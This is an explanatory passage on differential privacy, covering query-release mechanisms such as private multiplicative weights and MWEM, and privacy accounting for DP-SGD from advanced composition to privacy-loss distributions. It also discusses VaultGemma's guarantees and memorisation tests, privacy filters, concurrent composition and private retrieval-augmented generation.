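When a query arrives, the mechanism compares the guess's answer with a noisy version of the true one. If the two are close, it releases the guess's answer. If the guess's answer is too low, the mechanism raises the weight of every row that satisfies the query and lowers the weight of the rest. If it is too high, the mechanism does the opposite.

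Each such update reduces the KL divergence between the guess and the real database by at least about 1/n. The divergence is at most ln|X| at the start, so, ignoring logarithmic factors, there can be only about n updates, however many queries the analyst asks. Almost all of the privacy loss comes from the rounds with updates, and the proof adds up their losses with the same kind of argument as advanced composition.

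The error is again about √n times logarithmic factors. Unlike boosting, the mechanism doesn't need the queries in advance, and the time for each query is nearly linear in |X|. *Iterative Constructions and Private Data Release*, by Gupta, Roth and Ullman, later tightened the mechanism's error bound to about √(n log|Q|/ε) · log^(1/4)|X|. Ullman's *Private Multiplicative Weights Beyond Linear Queries* (2015) describes the method's worst-case accuracy as asymptotically optimal for large sets of linear queries, where each row contributes a number and the answer is the sum.

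Hardt, Ligett and McSherry (2010), in *A Simple and Practical Algorithm for Differentially Private Data Release*, turned the idea into a short program called MWEM, for queries known in advance. In each round, MWEM privately picks a query on which its current guess is badly wrong, measures it with Laplace noise and updates the guess. If the ε values of the rounds are simply added up, the error grows like n^(2/3), as in the 2008 result. Using the advanced composition theorem to bound the total reduces this growth to √n for the same algorithm.

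In experiments on real data, MWEM was up to a thousand times as accurate as earlier methods for range queries, which count the records between two values. A version that stores its guess in compressed form handled real data with |X| as large as 2^77. The hardness results concern the worst case, and many real datasets are easier.

### Later uses of boosting for queries

The running time of multiplicative weights depends on the size of the data universe, while that of the boosting step depends only on the number of queries and the speed of the base generator. Dwork, Nikolov and Talwar (2013) used this difference in *Efficient Algorithms for Privately Releasing Marginals via Convex Relaxations*. Their fast geometric algorithm for marginals guaranteed a small average error under any distribution of queries, but could be far off on a few of them. Such an algorithm is nearly a base synopsis generator,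 and boosting turned its average guarantee into one for every query.

The extra error μ depends on the size of the synopsis, so the algorithm's output first had to be compressed. The algorithm represents its answers as products of long vectors, and a random projection shortens the vectors while almost preserving the products. For two-way marginals on d attributes, the final error is about √n · d^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, and the running time is polynomial in n and d. Earlier algorithms with comparable error took time exponential in d. Jonathan Ullman and Vadhan had shown that, if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time private algorithm can produce synthetic data that is accurate for all two-way marginals. Their result doesn't apply to the boosted algorithm, which outputs a set of synopses and takes the median of their answers instead of producing a synthetic database.

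### Boosting for people

The 2010 paper also mentions "boosting for people", in which the database is a training set and boosting reweights people's rows, as in ordinary AdaBoost. It leaves the details to the full version for lack of space. This kind of boosting can endanger privacy because AdaBoost keeps raising the weight of examples that are hard to classify. If one person's row ended up with most of the weight, the next rule would reveal a great deal about that person.

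The remedy is to cap the weights. The original algorithm capped them privately, but had to carry extra information about its earlier distributions from round to round. Its designers suggested that an existing "smooth" boosting method, which never gives any example too much weight, might lead to a simpler algorithm.

Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell (2020) found such an algorithm in *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting*. In each round it recomputes the weights from the rules so far and then applies the cap once, so it needs no other memory. They used it to learn halfspaces, rules that classify points by which side of a plane they fall on. When every point is at least a distance τ from the plane, the number of examples needed grows like 1/τ² and does not depend on the dimension. The learner also tolerates a small rate of random errors in the labels.

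In *Private Boosted Decision Trees via Smooth Re-Weighting*, Asadi, Carmosino and colleagues (2022) tested the algorithm on three classification tasks using decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. For ε below 1, the boosted stumps improved on other private methods in accuracy, model simplicity or both. Without privacy, trees of three to seven levels usually do better than stumps. Asadi and colleagues suggest that stumps are less affected by the noise that privacy requires on small samples.

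### Query release in 2026

Research on large sets of counting queries now builds mostly on multiplicative weights. In *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation*, Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2026) set out the best possible error rates under approximate differential privacy. When there are few queries, the best error grows like √|Q|, as it does when noise is added to each answer separately. When the data universe is small, it grows like √|X|. When the database is small compared with both the number of queries and the universe, the best rate is still Hardt and Rothblum's.

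All known algorithms that reach these rates for every set of queries take time exponential in the number of attributes. Ghazi and colleagues avoid this for query sets with a simple structure. They build a graph connecting each query to the attributes it involves, and their running time is exponential only in the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. The US Census Bureau's published hierarchical counts are among the easy cases.

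MWEM also spends time in each round finding a badly answered query, normally by checking all |Q| queries. *Fast-MWEM* (Haris, Choi and Laksanawisit, 2026) reduces this to about √|Q| checks by using a search index to find the most likely candidates. Its privacy proof applies the advanced composition theorem across the rounds. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

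A mechanism optimal for the hardest set of queries may add far more noise than an easier set requires. Nikolov and Tang (2026), in *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries*, address this for analysts who choose each query after seeing the previous answers. Their mechanism keeps a public guess and corrects it only when a private test finds a large error, much as multiplicative weights does. Its error is within logarithmic factors of the best achievable with correlated Gaussian noise when every query is given in advance. For sufficiently large databases, no private mechanism can do much better, so choosing queries adaptively increases the error by at most logarithmic factors.

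## How the theorem led to privacy accounting for machine learning

Training a machine learning model on personal data is also a composition problem. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, improves a model through a long series of small changes, each calculated from some of the training examples. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues note in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) that training queries the data thousands of times. The composition is adaptive because each change depends on the model that the earlier steps produced.

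Advanced composition applies to this process, but its formula uses only ε and δ from each step. Later methods used more information about the steps and got much smaller totals for the same training run. Calculating these totals is called privacy accounting, and a method or program that does it is called an accountant.

### One step of private training

The private version of the method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, used it to train neural networks, refining earlier private versions of gradient descent. Each step has four parts:

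1. Put each training example into a batch independently with probability q.
2. For each example in the batch, compute the gradient, a vector showing how the model's error on that example changes with each of its parameters. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

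Gradients have to be shrunk, or clipped, because they have no natural maximum length. After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by a vector of length at most C, so C is the sensitivity and σ is the amount of noise relative to C. Sampling gives further protection because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given example. At q = 0.01, each example is left out of about 99 steps in 100. When a step's ε is small, sampling multiplies it by roughly q.

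The guarantee covers the models from every step, so it holds even if an attacker sees all of them. Abadi and colleagues point out that there is generally no useful bound on how much one example can affect the final parameters, which makes it hard to protect privacy by adding noise only to the finished model.

For Gaussian noise without sampling, the privacy loss has a Gaussian distribution. Steinke shows that in the worst case its mean is 1/(2σ²) and its standard deviation is 1/σ. At σ = 4 these are about 0.03 and 0.25. The loss has no upper limit, so the step isn't ε-differentially private for any ε. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for a curve of pairs, with δ falling as ε rises. Applying the 2010 theorem requires picking one pair from this curve and ignoring the rest.

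### The best bound from ε and δ alone

Some of the excess in the 2010 formula comes from two inexact steps in the proof, an upper bound on the mean loss followed by Azuma's inequality, and does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. Kairouz and colleagues removed this excess by finding a single worst-case mechanism for each ε and δ.

With probability δ, this mechanism reveals which of two adjacent databases is the real one. Otherwise it gives a randomised response, with a privacy loss of either +ε or −ε. Kairouz and colleagues proved that anyone with its output can simulate any other (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism on those two databases, using only extra randomness. So no mechanism with the same parameters can reveal more, and k runs of this one reveal at least as much as any k such mechanisms an adversary could choose.

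This makes an exact calculation possible. Take δ = 0, and let P(j) and Q(j) be the probabilities that j of the k responses point to x when the real database is x or x′ respectively. Both are binomial probabilities. For a total of ε′, the smallest valid δ′ is

δ′ = Σ max(P(j) − e^(ε′) · Q(j), 0),

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k. If each mechanism also has a δ above zero, the overall δ is 1 − (1 − δ)^k(1 − δ′), slightly less than the kδ + δ′ of the 2010 theorem.

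Murtagh and Vadhan (2016), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, found in numerical tests that the exact bound gives an ε 30 to 40 per cent lower than the 2010 formula does. They also studied how to combine k analyses with different parameters. When all k analyses have the same ε, the total loss depends only on how many responses are truthful, so there are k + 1 cases. If the values of ε differ, the loss also depends on which responses are truthful, and there can be 2^k cases.

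Murtagh and Vadhan proved that computing the optimum is then #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. This holds even if every δ is zero and the ε values have a small sum. They also adapted a method for counting solutions to knapsack problems into an algorithm that approximates the optimum as closely as desired in polynomial time. They built the algorithm into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to release.

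### Tracking moments of the privacy loss

Optimal composition treats every step as the worst-case mechanism for its ε and δ, but a DP-SGD step is much less revealing than that. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues uses the actual noise and sampling. For each step and a range of positive numbers λ, it computes

α(λ) = ln E[e^(λ · loss)],

taking the largest value over all adjacent databases. These quantities add up over the steps, even when the steps are adaptive. By Markov's inequality, the whole process is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

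δ = e^(α_total(λ) − λε),

and the accountant uses whichever λ gives the best result.

The same idea is implicit in the 2010 proof, since the standard proof of Azuma's inequality bounds these moments too. Suppose that all we know about a loss is that it lies between −ε and ε and has a mean of at most ε²/2. Hoeffding's lemma then gives α(λ) ≤ λ(λ + 1)ε²/2. Adding this up over k steps and choosing the best λ gives a total of

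ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε²/2,

which is the advanced composition formula with Steinke's sharper bound on the mean. The moments accountant improves on it by replacing the general bound on α(λ) with a numerical calculation for the sampled Gaussian step.

Abadi and colleagues applied advanced composition and the moments accountant to the same training procedure with the same noise, so the difference in ε came entirely from the analysis. They set q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10^−5. After 100 epochs, or 10,000 steps, advanced composition gave an ε of 9.34 and the moments accountant gave 1.26. After 400 epochs, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55. An ε of 24.22 allows the probability of an outcome to rise by a factor of about 33 billion, while 2.55 allows a factor of about 13.

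At λ = 19, α is about 0.00124 for one step and 12.4 for 10,000 steps. Setting δ = 10^−5 then gives the earlier figure, ε = (12.4 + ln 100,000)/19 ≈ 1.26.

Two newer definitions of privacy use the moments directly. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) sets out both. Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, limits the Rényi divergence of a chosen order τ > 1. This divergence equals α(τ − 1)/(τ − 1), so the guarantee bounds one moment. Zero-concentrated differential privacy requires the divergence to be at most ρτ for every order τ. It grew out of a 2016 definition by Dwork and Rothblum, who wrote the 2010 paper with Vadhan.

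Under zero-concentrated differential privacy, each mechanism has a single parameter ρ, and the ρ values of successive mechanisms add. Gaussian noise has ρ = 1/(2σ²). A total of ρ gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), so the growth of ε with the square root of the number of analyses appears only in this final conversion.

### Computing the whole distribution

Markov's inequality gives only an upper bound on δ, so moment methods still overestimate the privacy loss. A privacy-loss-distribution accountant avoids this by computing the distribution of the total loss L. The exact δ for any ε is then the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)).

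When the privacy losses from separate steps are independent, the distribution of their sum is the convolution of their distributions. The fast Fourier transform computes this quickly, even for many thousands of steps. The accountant also needs a dominating pair, a pair of distributions at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs on any two adjacent databases. For a DP-SGD step, one distribution is pure Gaussian noise and the other is a mixture in which the noise is shifted by the sensitivity with probability q. The same pair works for any current model parameters, so the method is valid for adaptive training as long as q, σ and the number of steps are set in advance.

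The table compares these methods on the earlier example of 10,000 counts, all of which one person can change by 1. The total ε is 1, and δ is 10^−6 except under basic composition, where it is zero.

| Method of accounting | Type of noise | Standard deviation on each count |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | Laplace | 14,000 |
| Advanced composition | Laplace | 770 |
| Optimal composition | Laplace | 600 |
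| Zero-concentrated privacy | Gaussian | 535 |
| Full privacy loss distribution | Gaussian | 420 |

By far the largest gain came in 2010. The later gains in this example are modest because each count has a tiny ε and there is no sampling. At such a small ε, the privacy loss from Laplace noise is nearly always close to +ε or −ε, so the noise behaves almost exactly like the worst-case mechanism.

### VaultGemma

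Sampling makes a far bigger difference in the training of a large language model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, trained from the start with DP-SGD. The training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) long. A privacy-loss-distribution accountant gave an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence.

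The 2010 theorem would give no useful guarantee for this run. To keep the total δ to 1.1 × 10^−10, each step could have a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−15. The training data contain about 13 trillion tokens, or 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. With the noise level used, σ ≈ 0.61, a rough calculation puts the ε of one step at about 1.7. That is too high for advanced composition to help, and adding up the ε of every step gives about 170,000. Optimal composition would also give a total above 100,000. The privacy loss from almost every step is actually close to zero, but a single pair of ε and δ doesn't show this.

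The reported δ is about one divided by the number of sequences, which is larger than is usually recommended. This is less worrying for DP-SGD than for a mechanism that sometimes publishes a whole row, because the same training run also satisfies differential privacy with a much smaller δ and a somewhat higher ε.

A bigger limitation is that the guarantee protects one sequence, while a person's information may appear in many. Long documents can be split across several sequences, and the sampling of source datasets could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy of a sequence counting as a separate unit. For seven copies, the general rule for groups gives an ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10^−5. The true protection may be better, but an ε of 14 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of more than a million.

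Sinha and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples. It never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. However, they drew the samples uniformly, and most were probably passages that appear only once.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose 14,460 passages that models were more likely to have memorised because each occurs at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 per cent of the continuations exactly, compared with 10.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, neither of which was trained with differential privacy.

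The guarantee is weak for text that appears many times, so this result doesn't contradict it. It is also hard to say how much of the difference DP-SGD caused, because Llama has different training data and the Gemma 2 model is twice VaultGemma's size. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't confirm that the passages were in it. They also found details of real people in two of 200 responses to simple prompts about names and contact details, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove memorisation.

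### Budgets chosen along the way

The 2010 theorem lets an analyst choose each mechanism in light of earlier results, but each mechanism's ε and δ must be fixed in advance. Someone training a model might want to reduce the noise once progress slows, or stop early and save the remaining privacy budget. Ryan Rogers and colleagues introduced privacy filters in 2016 to allow this. A filter checks each proposed analysis and blocks any that would take the total privacy loss over a fixed budget.

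For pure differential privacy, it is enough to add up the ε values and stop when the total reaches the budget. The same approach works for Rényi privacy and for Gaussian differential privacy, which compares a mechanism to Gaussian noise using a single parameter, μ = 1/σ. For Gaussian differential privacy, the values to add up are the μ². In all these cases, choosing parameters along the way gives the same guarantee as fixing them in advance.

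Two groups independently proved that doing the same with full privacy loss distributions can fail. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rounds, where the second analysis can be either A or B. A has the larger δ at low values of ε, and B has the larger δ at high values. After the first result, the analyst knows how much privacy loss has already occurred and can pick whichever analysis is more likely to push the total over the limit. Always choosing A or always choosing B would stay within the budget, but choosing between them based on the first result can exceed it.

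In *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026), Tran, Koskela and colleagues showed that the problem also arises with the sampled Gaussian steps of DP-SGD. It doesn't affect runs with a fixed schedule, like VaultGemma's. If the schedule changes with the results, a Rényi filter is still valid but gives a looser bound. A Gaussian filter is poorly suited to sampled steps, because the μ of a step remains 1/σ however low the sampling rate is.

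Regehr and colleagues proved a limit on how far the exact filter can exceed its intended privacy loss. For mechanisms whose outputs on adjacent datasets are equally hard to distinguish in either direction, the true ε and δ are at most the intended ε + 1 and δ, each multiplied by a factor that grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Nobody yet knows whether the logarithm is necessary. The same researchers also designed a better Gaussian filter, which on average allows about 57 per cent more small pure-private queries than the earlier one when the budget is large compared with each query.

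### Several mechanisms at once

The 2010 experiment also requires each mechanism to finish before the next begins. But some mechanisms, such as Hardt and Rothblum's multiplicative weights mechanism, answer questions over a long period, and an analyst might use two of them at once, basing each question to one on the latest answer from the other. Vadhan and Wang began the study of this problem in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021). The privacy guarantee might not carry over to this setting, because some cryptographic protocols that are secure when run one after another become insecure when run at the same time.

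Vadhan and Wang proved that the optimal composition bound still holds if every mechanism is purely private. One randomised response can simulate an entire conversation with such a mechanism, whatever the analyst asks, so interleaving k conversations reveals no more than k randomised responses would. For mechanisms with δ above zero, they proved a bound on the total δ that was worse than basic composition's by a factor of up to e^ε, where ε is the total over all the mechanisms.

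In *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022), Lyu closed this gap and proved matching results for Rényi and zero-concentrated privacy. Vadhan and Wanrong Zhang independently proved the result for δ above zero. An adversary therefore gains nothing by interleaving questions, and the composition bounds still hold when analysts share their answers. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) extends such theorems to datasets that change while the questions continue.

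### Answering questions from private documents

The composition theorem helps much less when each output has a large ε, as in many private systems for retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers a question using documents it looks up in a collection. Zhang (2026) surveyed these systems in *From One Query to Many* and found that for several of them, the reported ε covers only one answer and ranges from 1 to 40.

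For 100 answers at ε = 1 each and a total δ of 10^−6, basic composition gives a total ε of 100 and optimal composition gives about 83.5. At ε = 2 each, basic composition gives 200 and optimal composition gives 199.6. The worst-case mechanism is randomised response, which at ε = 2 is truthful 88 per cent of the time. All 100 answers are then truthful with a probability of about 3 in a million, which exceeds δ, so the total ε has to be almost as high as the simple sum. At ε = 1, that probability is about 2 in 10^14, far below δ.

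These systems also cannot easily benefit from sampling as DP-SGD does, because they choose the documents most relevant to the question, and that choice is neither random nor independent of the data. A system could first take a random sample of the collection, but the sample would probably leave out the few documents needed to answer the question.

Zhang describes two ways to limit the total privacy loss. A system can give each document its own budget and stop using the document when the budget runs out. If each use adds ε to a document's privacy loss and the document may be used M times, its total loss is at most Mε, however many questions people ask. Popular documents use up their budgets first, so later answers on common topics may get worse. The system can instead release a private synthetic version of the collection once and answer every question from that. The privacy loss then stays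 fixed, but the answers can't draw on any detail missing from the synthetic version.
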